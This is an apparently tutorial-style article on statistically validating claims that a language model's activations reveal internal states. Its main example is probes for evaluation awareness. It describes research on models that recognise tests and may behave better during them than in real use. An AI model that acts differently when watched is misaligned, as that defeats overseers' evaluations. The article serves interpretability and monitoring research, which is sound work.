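# How to validate claimed internal state changes in language model activations

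## Hidden states, directions and projections

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make the prediction, it computes many intermediate values, called activations, which researchers record to study how the model works. They often report that the activations moved along some direction and conclude that the model entered a different internal state, such as registering that its prompt was a test or dropping its usual role of helpful assistant. Measuring the movement is simple, but the conclusion is harder to justify because activations also move when the wording, topic or length of a prompt changes. A direction labelled "being tested" may represent something more ordinary, such as the prompt's length.

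Safety researchers want such readings because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking a model whether it is being tested reveals the test. Researchers can read the activations without asking, and developers such as Anthropic already use activation readings when they audit a model.

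### The hidden state and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which its layers update in turn. The list for one token after one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. It is written as a vector $h_{\ell,t} \in \mathbb{R}^d$, where $\ell$ is the layer number, $t$ is the token's position, and $d$, the width of the model, is the number of entries in the list. The smallest model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers.

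A layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream:

$$h_{\ell,t} = e_t + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( a_{k,t} + m_{k,t} \right)$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding, $a_{k,t}$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $m_{k,t}$ is what the layer's MLP, a small network that works on each token separately, adds. An attention head takes information from the hidden state of an earlier token and adds a version of it to the hidden state of a later one. Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A word near the start of a prompt can therefore affect hidden states hundreds of tokens later.

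The residual stream has no preferred set of axes. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space, and the weights that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to expect coordinate 1,207 to mean anything by itself. Researchers instead look for directions, which can combine all 4,096 coordinates, on the working assumption that many concepts correspond to one direction each. This assumption has worked well in practice, though Nguyen and colleagues cite work on features that no single direction captures.

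Every hidden state has a site, which is its layer and token position. A statement about activations is incomplete without the site, because the same model on the same prompt can give opposite readings at two different sites.

### Making a direction

The commonest recipe needs only subtraction. Collect texts that have the property of interest and texts that lack it, record the hidden state at the same site in each, average within the two groups, and subtract one average from the other. Dividing the result by its own length leaves a unit vector:

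$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu_1$ is the mean hidden state with the property and $\mu_0$ the mean without it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of methods for detecting and controlling concepts in language models, found this difference in means among the best methods for detection.

Computing a direction can take very little data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contained "You are talking to a real user:" and the other contained "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The order of subtraction determines how to read the scores. The paper subtracted the evaluator prompts' activations from the user prompts' activations at the last token, so a high score means that the prompt looks like ordinary use and a low score means that it looks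 like a test.

The other recipe trains a classifier. A linear probe multiplies each hidden state by a set of weights and turns the result into a probability that the property is present:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i [\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,]$, where $y_i$ is 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the rest. The direction is again $w$ divided by its length. A difference in means points from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. A probe trained on the same data can give a different direction if that separates the labels better, for instance by putting less weight on coordinates that vary a lot within both groups. Many papers, including those of Nguyen and Heidari, call a difference in means a probe too.

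Both methods find whatever separates the two sets of text, which may not be what the labels describe. If every test prompt is also a multiple-choice question, the direction may well represent the multiple-choice format rather than whether the prompt is a test.

### From projection to effect size

To read a hidden state, take its dot product with the direction. The result is the projection:

$$s_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} \cdot v_\ell = \lVert h_{\ell,t} \rVert \cos\theta$$

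where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. In two dimensions, with $v = (0.6,\, 0.8)$ and $h = (2,\, 1)$, the projection is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0$. It can grow because the hidden state has turned towards the direction or simply because it has become longer. Some researchers remove the effect of length by reporting only $\cos\theta$, the cosine similarity.

Most analyses reduce the many tokens of a prompt to one number. Heidari and colleagues use the last token, Nguyen and colleagues average over all tokens, and Wu and colleagues keep the highest score. This choice can determine the result. A common measure is the AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen text with the property scores above a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is chance. In all six models that Heidari and colleagues tested, the best layer exceeded 0.7. In one of them, Nemotron3-49B, the last token gave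 about 0.8 in the earliest layers and roughly chance in all later ones, but averaging over tokens also revealed a separation in the middle layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to position. It tested ten probes for predicting whether a model would emit a certain marker. The best of them reached a median AUC of 0.661 just before the model began its reasoning and 0.609 at the reasoning's first token. Later in the reasoning, scores on two of the four benchmarks fell to near chance.

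Raw projections have no natural unit, and their scale varies from layer to layer and model to model. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between two group means by the spread within the groups. This is Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_0}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_0-1)s_0^2}{n_1+n_0-2}}$$

with $n_1$ and $n_0$ the group sizes and $s_1$ and $s_0$ the standard deviations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) applies it to probe outputs. The standard error there is the square root of $1/n_0 + 1/n_1 + d^2/(2N)$, where $N$ is the two group sizes added together. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.74.

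Prompts often come in matched pairs, which allow a second version of $d$, called $d_z$. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a primer for experimental researchers, defines $d_z$ as the mean of the within-pair differences divided by their standard deviation. When the two groups have equal spread and the members of a pair correlate at $r$, $d_z = d / \sqrt{2(1-r)}$. At $r = 0.9$, a $d$ of 0.5 corresponds to a $d_z$ of 1.1 for the same data, so a report has to state which of the two it gives.

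By convention, a $d$ of 0.5 counts as medium, but it is easy to reach in activation space. A large $d$ shows that activations changed, and inserting three tokens into a text can be enough to change them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) inserted three tokens into 64-token texts that contained no reasoning. It then measured features that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting hidden states into many components, had associated with reasoning. With the most effective way of inserting tokens for each feature, the average $d$ exceeded 0.5 in all 14 configurations and 1.0 in six.

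### Three kinds of comparison

Most claims that a model's internal state has changed are based on comparing projections between prompts, across a conversation, or between two versions of the model, and each type of comparison leaves different variables uncontrolled.

A comparison between prompts keeps the model and the site fixed and changes the input, but real prompts differ in many ways at once. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests, then rewrote chat requests in benchmark format. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewrites as evaluations, but none of the informal evaluations written as free-form prompts. A tighter design also keeps the model's output the same. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study, Claude models copied a given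 sentence under instructions either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. The hidden states on the copied sentence aligned more closely with the direction for that word when the models were told to think about it. Both prompts contained the word, so its presence alone cannot explain the difference.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's hidden states from turn to turn by projecting them onto a direction. They built the direction by subtracting the model's average hidden state when playing various characters from its average in its default manner. They ran 100 conversations in each of four subject areas, up to 15 turns long, and averaged the projection over each response. The projection stayed fairly steady in conversations about coding or writing and fell when the user sought emotional support or discussed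 the nature of AI. Much of this apparent drift may be a reaction to the latest user message rather than a state that builds up over time. The content of that message predicted the projection of the next response well ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77) but predicted the change since the previous response poorly ($R^2$ of 0.10).

A direction's meaning can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. After several turns of a conversation about the model's own consciousness, answers on that subject that had projected as factual now projected as non-factual, and vice versa. Answers to basic science questions mostly kept their original classification. Replaying a script that another model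 had written produced the same reversal. The model may have changed what it represents as true, or the direction may no longer track truth in that setting. The projections are consistent with both interpretations.

The usual way to compare two versions of a model is to run the same text through both and subtract the hidden states, $\delta_{\ell,t} = h^{\text{new}}_{\ell,t} - h^{\text{old}}_{\ell,t}$. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with models that had received extra training on a single narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They averaged the differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts and could still identify the subject from the result. They suspect overfitting, and mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces. A shift between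 versions may therefore be a constant offset that appears on any input. The direction used for projection can also change during training. Heidari and colleagues refitted their direction at four training stages of the open Olmo3 models. The directions from the three later stages had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, but their similarity to the direction from the base model was only 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.83 in the 32-billion one. Projecting both versions onto one fixed direction therefore measures one of them more accurately than the other.

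### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher studies a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the same dimensions as the small Llama 3 model. She writes 60 matched pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but the opening sentence presents it as part of an evaluation in one and as a user's request in the other. The model generates 200 tokens in response to each prompt, giving 120 responses, 24,000 generated tokens and, across all layers, 768,000 hidden states.

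She has made a "being tested" direction at layer 20 by difference in means, using a separate set of prompts. She projects the layer-20 hidden state of every generated token onto this direction and averages the projections over each response. The mean projection is 3.1 in the evaluation condition and 2.5 in the user condition, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in both, so $d = 0.6$. The formula above, which ignores the pairing, gives a 95% interval for $d$ of 0.23 to 0.97. The within-pair differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, so $d_z = 0.75$. She concludes that the model enters a distinct internal state when it faces a test.

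What she has measured is a higher average projection in one condition. All of these remain possible, several of them together:

- The model represents that it faces a test, as she says.
- Attention heads carried traces of the word "evaluation" from the prompt into the generated tokens, as they might have done with any other word.
- The opening sentences differ in format, tone or length, and the direction responds to that, as Devbunova's probe responded to benchmark layout.
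- The model wrote different text in the two conditions, and the projection reflects the words on the page.
- The texts behind the direction differed in some other respect, such as formality, and the direction stands for that.
- Hidden states are longer in one condition, which raises the projection on many directions at once.
- A random direction would show a gap of similar size, because prompts that differ at all leave differences scattered through the 4,096 dimensions.
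- She looked at all 32 layers and settled on layer 20 because the gap was widest there.
- A handful of the 60 pairs, or the first few of the 200 tokens, produce most of the gap.
- The projection climbed gradually through each response, and there was never a distinct state to enter. An average over 200 tokens cannot tell a climb from a jump.
- The information is present at layer 20 and nothing downstream uses it. Only interventions on the hidden states (patching, erasure, steering) bear on that.

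## Stating the claim so that a result could refute it

The researcher in the invented example concluded that her model enters a distinct internal state when it faces a test. No single result could refute this conclusion. If the gap disappeared on new prompts at layer 20, she could look for it at layer 23. If a random direction showed the same gap, she could reply that the state is spread over many directions. Her conclusion also combines several claims that need different evidence.

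### Five levels of claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The projection differs between conditions | A gap on new prompt pairs, at a site chosen beforehand | On new pairs the gap is close to zero or reversed, with a narrow interval |
| The difference is specific to being tested | The gap remains when format, length, tone and topic match | Changing only the format moves the projection just as much, or a shuffled-label direction shows the same gap |
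| The model switches between regimes | Projections form two groups and stay in one of them for many tokens | Projections climb gradually from one level to the other |
| The model uses the state | Editing the hidden state along the direction changes the output as predicted, and more than a control edit of equal size does | Control edits of equal size change the output just as much |
| The state matters for safety | Changing the state changes behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, on prompts like those in real use | The behaviour stays the same, or the link disappears on new kinds of prompt |

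The claims get stronger down the table, except that showing a model uses a state does not require showing a regime change. A model can use a state that changes gradually.

A high AUROC is not enough to establish the second claim. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example. Let $T$ be 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the rest, let $N$ be another binary attribute, and score each text by $s = T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Texts with the property score at least 1 and the others score at most $\alpha$, so the AUROC is 1. But the score still changes whenever $N$ changes and $T$ stays the same.

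Klein trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B to detect whether restaurant reviews praised the service, using reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Nine of the probes were statistically equivalent in AUROC. Edits that reversed only the opinion of the food moved their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the distance between the scores for good and bad service. When the training reviews had unrelated opinions of food and service, the shift for the most accurate probes fell to between 2% and 28%.

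Reading a state from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model uses it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied whether Gemma shows the realization effect, a pattern in human risk-taking that depends on whether a loss is final or only on paper. A linear readout of the residual stream succeeded, but steering did not control the model's choices.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, sums up the distinctions as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". The study gave models a hint naming a wrong answer and asked whether their later explanations of that answer drew on the hint. The four terms then mean:

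- **Present:** a probe can recover the hint from the hidden states.
- **Attributed:** a few components account for most of the measured effect on the explanation.
- **Perturbable:** editing a site changes the explanation, as it would at any site that matters for writing fluent text.
- **Causally used:** swapping one hint for another at that site moves the explanation towards the new hint, and does so more than a comparable edit that carries no hint.

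Researchers often blur these claims through the verbs they choose. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence for them. The count depends on how one reads words such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. In their example, a probe that predicts refusal supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, and a successful edit supports the claim that editing there changes refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that anyone has found the model's refusal mechanism.

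Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to say whether a claim is causal and to list the assumptions behind it. For each main assumption, researchers should test it, show how the conclusion would change without it, or name a finding that would count against it. None of the ten papers they audited had a section for such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but its coders read only abstracts, which would rarely mention one.

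### Four ways a shift can mislead

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, all of which can affect a shift in projection.

**Estimation error** means the number is unreliable. The researcher's interval for $d$ was wide but still too optimistic, because she had picked the layer with the widest gap. More data and a correction for multiple tests address this.

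**Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Reporting a projection assumes that one direction captures the property. Eftekharizadeh first used a single direction for the hint, which could name any of up to seven answer options, and it failed on held-out development items. A later model with a separate vector for each option explained about 94% of the variation between hints in Qwen3-1.7B. A "being tested" direction might also average over exam questions, staged emergencies and other things that the language model represents separately. Reporting how much of the difference between conditions lies outside the direction would help reveal this.

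**Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. The paper illustrates it with a tiny network that copies its input $X$, either 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output always equals $X$. If a researcher switches off $B$ by setting it to 0, the output still equals $X$, so $A$ seems to produce it. Switching off $A$ instead gives equally good evidence for $B$. Neither explanation is simpler, because the two nodes are interchangeable. But if the researcher sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas it would output 0 if $B$ alone determined the output. The same intervention on $B$ rules out $A$ alone, so the correct explanation must include both nodes.

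The researcher faces the same problem if her evaluation prompts are all more formal than her user prompts. The explanations "being tested" and "formality" then predict the same projections. More prompts of the same kind, however many, would not separate the two explanations, but a few formal prompts that are not tests might.

Steering has its own version of the problem, which Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, derive with a little algebra. Adding a small multiple $\alpha v$ of a vector to the hidden state changes the model's output scores by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ holds the sensitivity of each score to each coordinate. If another vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then

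$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and the model's behaviour cannot show whether $v$ or $v + v_0$ is the "real" direction. They also compared vectors from two different recipes. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B the two had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the sentiment of the resulting texts differed by a $d$ of only 0.19. That comparison is weaker evidence than the algebra, since two vectors that both did very little would also give a small $d$.

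**Claim mismatch** means measuring one thing and making a claim about another. In the invented example, the researcher measured an average over 200 tokens and claimed that the model enters a state. The paper's demonstration, in which a probe predicts film-review sentiment from a BERT model with random weights, combines claim mismatch with estimation error.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the most fundamental of the four problems, because better estimates of the same quantities do not solve it.

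### Exploration and objections

These demands apply to testing a hypothesis. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is done to find hypotheses, and studies of what people understand from an explanation. Scanning 32 layers for the widest gap is a good way to find a candidate layer, but it is a mistake to present the 60 pairs that suggested layer 20 as evidence for layer 20.

The paper also answers five opposing views. One is that the failures call for better methods, not more statistics. The paper replies that many of the better methods, such as random baselines and limits on probe capacity, are already statistical remedies. Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that researchers should look for it. They also need identifiability, because their evidence has to single out that algorithm. Others would choose the simplest explanation, which helps but cannot decide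 between $A$ and $B$. A fourth group treats explanations as descriptive statistics. Descriptive statistics are enough to support the claim that a projection differs, but a claim about use concerns what happens when someone edits the hidden state.

Pragmatists judge a method only by whether it works on a useful task. They have a good point about monitoring, where a probe that catches bad behaviour is valuable whatever it represents. The paper answers that a method can score well for a bad reason if nobody compares it with a null. Joshi and colleagues add that success on one dataset gives little assurance of success on the next unless the evidence rules out explanations that would fail there. A pragmatist can still avoid most of the burden of evidence by reporting how often the probe is right on new data and making no claim about an internal state.

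### Fixing the choices in advance

A claim is refutable only if the researcher cannot adjust it after seeing the result. Eftekharizadeh divided 2,116 multiple-choice questions into a development split of 202, a selection split of 298 and a test split of 1,616. A hash, a fixed calculation on each question's identifier, determined its split, so nobody could later move a question that gave an unwelcome result. Related texts should also stay in the same split. Klein, for example, kept all versions of a restaurant review together.

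The procedure has four steps:

1. Build the direction on the development split, try alternatives and choose the site. Failures at this stage are harmless. This is where Eftekharizadeh replaced the single direction with one vector per option.
2. Run the whole analysis on the selection split to check that it works.
3. Write down the site, the formula, the nulls, the sample size and the result that will count as a pass.
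4. Analyse the test split once. Eftekharizadeh's software would not repeat a completed run, and it closed the split after the three runs in the plan.

The choice of site must never depend on the outcome the edit is meant to show. Otherwise a researcher could try an edit at 32 layers, keep the layer where it worked and report that it works there. New data would correct the inflated estimate, but the comparison would still be unfair, because the layer was chosen from 32 to suit the real direction and not the control directions. Eftekharizadeh instead chose the layer where the hint was easiest to recover on held-out development questions. This rule may miss the site where the hint affects the explanation. It selected layer 2 or 3 in all four models, because a hint in the prompt is easiest to read in early layers.

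The researcher could choose the layer with the highest AUROC on the separate prompts she used to make the direction. If that is layer 20 again, she could write: "On 68 new pairs, the layer-20 projection, averaged over 200 generated tokens, will be higher in the evaluation condition, with a 95% interval for $d_z$ above zero." A paired $t$-test on 68 pairs has about a 90% chance of detecting a $d_z$ of 0.4. Planning for her original $d_z$ of 0.75 would be risky because the largest of 32 gaps probably overstates the true gap.

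Llama-3.2-1B shows why the last step matters. Eftekharizadeh erased the hint direction from the hidden state and measured how far the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation moved, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the hint. On the selection split the effect was +0.0018, with a 95% interval of +0.0003 to +0.0035, and neither control direction had a clear effect. It was tiny, but it looked real. On the test split it was −0.0006, with an interval of −0.0013 to +0.0001. The model, layer and procedure were the same, and only the questions had changed. (Replacing the hint component instead of erasing it did pass on the test split, but those edits were much larger than the control edits.)

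Fixed criteria can also be wrong, and they should be changed before the data are collected. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for signs that a model represents the option it is about to reject. One experiment originally required the decoder to get both answers right in 25% of pairs. Simulations showed that a decoder with no information could reach 50%, because its two guesses within a pair were not independent. Sion replaced the criterion before recording any activations for that experiment.

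### What a failed test allows

An earlier probe of Sion's, preregistered and run once on a sealed test set, reached a paired accuracy of 0.020, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice reached 0.195. Sion did not conclude that the model represents no alternatives, because a failed detection is evidence only about the probe and the cases tested.

Eftekharizadeh applies the same rule to interventions, so a failed intervention supports only the verdict "not established". The edit could miss a hint that lies in a different subspace, in a nonlinear form or across several token positions. Lin and Liu also note that removing a component may have no effect because the information is distributed. A failed test can mislead in the two-node network too, where switching off $A$ changes nothing even though $A$ is connected to the output and can produce it alone.

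A failed test can still refute a narrow claim. The Llama-3.2-1B result is good evidence that erasing this direction at layer 2 does not, on average, move the prediction by more than about 0.13% of the effect of changing the hint. It is almost no evidence about whether the hint affects the explanation by another route. The researcher's sentence about 68 new pairs is also refutable, because it names one direction, one site and one kind of prompt. A failure is more informative when positive controls show that the method can detect a known effect. In Sion's later experiment the positive controls succeeded, but decoding of the rejected option stayed at 52.1%, against 50% for chance ($p = 0.18$).

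A positive result must also show an effect larger than the control's, use two edits of similar size, and come from a comparison that isolates the property in the claim. Eftekharizadeh's design did not meet the last condition. It changed the hint but kept the answer fixed, so the hint went from agreeing with the answer to contradicting it. Even a result that met the other two conditions could have reflected that disagreement rather than which option the hint named.

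After a failure, the researcher may build a better direction, but she needs new prompts to test it. If she tries one direction after another on the same test split, one of them will eventually pass by chance.

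## Control conditions that rule out ordinary causes of a shift

The researcher's 68 new pairs can show that the layer-20 projection is higher when a prompt mentions an evaluation, but not why. To rule out each ordinary cause, she needs a separate control condition, made of inputs that share that ordinary feature with her test prompts but lack the property she claims.

| Ordinary cause | How it moves a projection | Control |
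|---|---|---|
| Different words | Attention heads carry traces of a word into later tokens | Minimal pairs, with several wordings of the property |
| Topic | Texts on different subjects differ along many directions | The same task in both conditions |
| Prompt length | Sums over tokens grow with the number of tokens | Placeholder text of equal length |
| Token position | The first token often has an unusual hidden state | The same positions in both conditions, without the first |
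| Chat format | Templates and answer options leave strong traces | A crossed design |
| Sampling temperature | It changes which words the model picks | One setting for both conditions, or a fixed text |
| The model's own text | Hidden states reflect the words on the page | An identical prefilled response under both prompts |

### Words, topic and length

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the wording that carries the property. Heidari and colleagues used 16 such pairs. The two prompts in each pair set the same task and matched in style, length and topic.

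Probes look more accurate when the texts being compared are less closely matched. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five probes for harmful requests. They reached an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad mix of harmful and harmless text, but 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 matched pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request. Within a pair, they still ranked the harmful request higher 83% to 93% of the time. But at their original thresholds they flagged at least 48 of the 70 harmless requests, so much of the score they gave each request must have come from something that both requests in a pair shared.

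The prompts in a minimal pair still differ in wording. If every evaluation prompt contains the word "evaluation", a direction that represents that word fits the data as well as one that represents being tested. Researchers can separate the two by adding prompts that imply a test without using the word, such as "Answers will be marked against a key", and prompts that use the word for an ordinary task, such as "Write an evaluation of this restaurant". A direction that represents being tested should respond to the first kind but not the second.

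An experiment needs a control for prompt length whenever one condition adds text. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, studied whether models infer connections that the data do not support. In one task, a model rated how strongly two possibly coincidental events were linked. Adding a reminder to consider alternative explanations, weigh the evidence and acknowledge uncertainty lowered the ratings. The researchers then compared sparse-autoencoder features with and without the reminder, but they summed each feature's activations over all the prompt's tokens, so a longer prompt could raise the totals by itself.

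One check replaced sums with averages, and the conclusions held. A second check replaced the reminder with a placeholder of about the same length, which only asked the model to read the scenario carefully, follow the rating scale and justify its answer. Both texts changed the activation of features for grammar and instructions, but only the real reminder substantially raised the features for analysis and causal reasoning and lowered those for story details.

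This is good evidence that neither length nor the presence of an extra instruction fully explains the shift. It is weaker evidence that the model had begun to reason differently, because the averages included the reminder's own tokens. The reminder is about weighing explanations, so the features may have activated on its words. Comparing only the tokens that both prompts share would remove the most direct form of this problem.

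Researchers who collect prompts instead of writing them can match lengths by sampling. Devbunova started with benchmark questions that had a median length of 248 characters and chat requests with a median of 113. She divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew an equal number of chat requests for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind.

### Token position

Averaging over tokens does not remove the effect of position. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared the averaged hidden states of related words and found cosine similarities near 1.000 for almost any pair, including random ones, because a single early token had activations large enough to dominate every average. Leaving out the first position solved the problem. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026)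 found that the norm of hidden states depends strongly on position within a prompt, especially at the first token, and varies less across generated tokens.

Averaging projections over a prompt's tokens can make a difference in length look like a shift in internal state. For example, if the first token has a projection of 100 and every other token has a projection of 2, the average is 6.9 for a 20-token prompt and 4.45 for a 40-token prompt, although no token's projection has changed. The researcher avoids this problem because she averages over 200 generated tokens in both conditions.

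### Crossing format with context

Some causes are hard to hold constant. Real evaluations tend to look like benchmarks and real requests tend to look like chat. A crossed design deals with this by including every combination of the two factors. Let $s_{EB}$ be the mean projection for evaluations in benchmark format, $s_{EC}$ for evaluations in chat format, and $s_{UB}$ and $s_{UC}$ for user requests in the same two formats. Then

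$$\text{context effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{EB}-s_{UB})+(s_{EC}-s_{UC})\right]$$

$$\text{format effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{EB}-s_{EC})+(s_{UB}-s_{UC})\right]$$

If the four means are 3.4, 2.6, 3.2 and 2.4, in that order, the context effect is 0.2 and the format effect is 0.8. A study that compared only benchmark evaluations with chat requests would report a shift of 1.0 and attribute all of it to context.

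Devbunova's experiment, in which a probe misclassified reformatted chat requests as evaluations, had this crossed structure. When she retrained the probe on all four combinations of format and label, so that format no longer predicted the label, it flagged only 7.2% of the reformatted requests and correctly classified all the informal evaluations. Rewriting chat requests in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on the first probe.

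The rewriting introduced its own confound, because the rewriting model filled in answers in some of the prompts. Before Devbunova removed them, the first probe flagged 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites, and afterwards it flagged 94% to 95%. The retrained probe's success also calls for some caution, because its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts. All the informal evaluations came from one dialogue dataset, which the probe may have learned to recognise.

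### The text the model has just written

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. It acts after the last layer, so it cannot change the hidden states for a fixed text. It affects which token comes next, and that token affects the hidden states that follow.

A measurement meant to detect a model's setting can instead pick up features of the text the model wrote. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) had four models write a factual, neutral or crazy sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judging their own temperature did no better than other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. These experiments tested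 self-reports, but a projection averaged over generated text can also reflect the text rather than the setting.

Text can carry traces of a shift that no reader would notice. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) steered two copies of a model with different random vectors as the copies answered 1,000 prompts. They fed the finished texts back through the model and trained a classifier on the resulting hidden states to tell which vector had shaped each text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false identifications, was 99.1%. A difference in hidden states over freely written responses may therefore come entirely from the model reading those responses.

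The control is to prefill the response with the same text under both prompts, as though the model had written it, and compare the hidden states on those tokens. In the Anthropic experiment, models copy a sentence while told to think or not to think about an unrelated word. A replication used prefilling with 14 open-weight models, including the Qwen3 family up to 235 billion parameters. In every model, the hidden states aligned with the word's direction more than with unrelated directions under the "think" instruction, and about as much as with unrelated directions under "don't think". The gap between the two instructions generally appeared in the later half of the layers. Prompts that merely affirmed or denied something about the word produced a much smaller gap, so negation alone does not explain the result.

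Using identical text rules out the written words as the cause of a shift, but the prompts still differ. A model told to think about bread has to keep track of that instruction, so the projection may reflect the word's relevance to the task rather than deliberate control of a state. Under "don't think", the model may store "avoid bread" along a different direction, which a projection onto the bread direction would miss. Holding an instruction and letting it shape later hidden states could reasonably be called control, but this is a weaker claim than saying the model monitors and adjusts its own activations. The effect appears in models with fewer than a billion parameters and shows no clear trend with size, which fits a simple mechanism where attention heads mark a word as important.

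*In-Context Neurofeedback* tested the stronger claim. In an earlier experiment, models saw sentences labelled by a probe and then imitated one of the labels, and the probe's output shifted accordingly. A model could cause that shift by writing a kind sentence for the "moral" label. In the new experiment, the model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without being told how the score was calculated. In one condition, a high output from a probe on the hidden states earned a high score. In another, a low output did, and in a third the score was random.

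On sentiment data at the middle layer, the probe's output rose over the turns in all three conditions, so comparing the first turn with the last would have suggested "control" even with random feedback. The proper comparison is between rewarding high outputs and rewarding low ones. It was made across four models, three datasets, five layers and two measures (the probe's output and the model's own report). The difference was significant and in the expected direction in 45 of 120 tests, and all the effect sizes were below 0.5. The positive results clustered in the sentiment data and in Qwen3-8B.

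Even those 45 results have an ordinary explanation. The model saw the same sentence in each condition, but with different scores in the conversation. Once the sentiment reading rises above the midpoint, the condition that rewards a high reading shows the model higher scores. Because high scores are good news, they could raise the reading further even if the model has no control over it.

The researcher can measure how much of her own gap of 0.6 comes from the text of the responses. She takes the responses that the model wrote under each prompt and runs every response under both prompts. This is another crossed design, so she can use the formulas above to divide the gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that depends on the response.

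### Does the input alone predict the shift?

Controls remove the causes that a researcher has thought of. An input-only baseline looks for causes she has missed, by asking how much a simple model can predict without any of the language model's processing:

1. For each prompt, average the token embeddings, which are the hidden states at layer 0, before any attention head has moved information between tokens.
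2. On the development split, fit a linear model that predicts the layer-20 projection from this average.
3. Predict the projections for held-out prompts.
4. Compare the predicted gap between conditions with the measured one.

If the baseline predicts a gap of 0.55 and the measured gap is 0.6, word choice alone can explain nearly all of it. With a single pair of opening sentences, the baseline will always succeed because the two sentences necessarily use different words. The check is informative only if the held-out prompts express the property in new words. For generated text, the check should also use the embeddings of the response.

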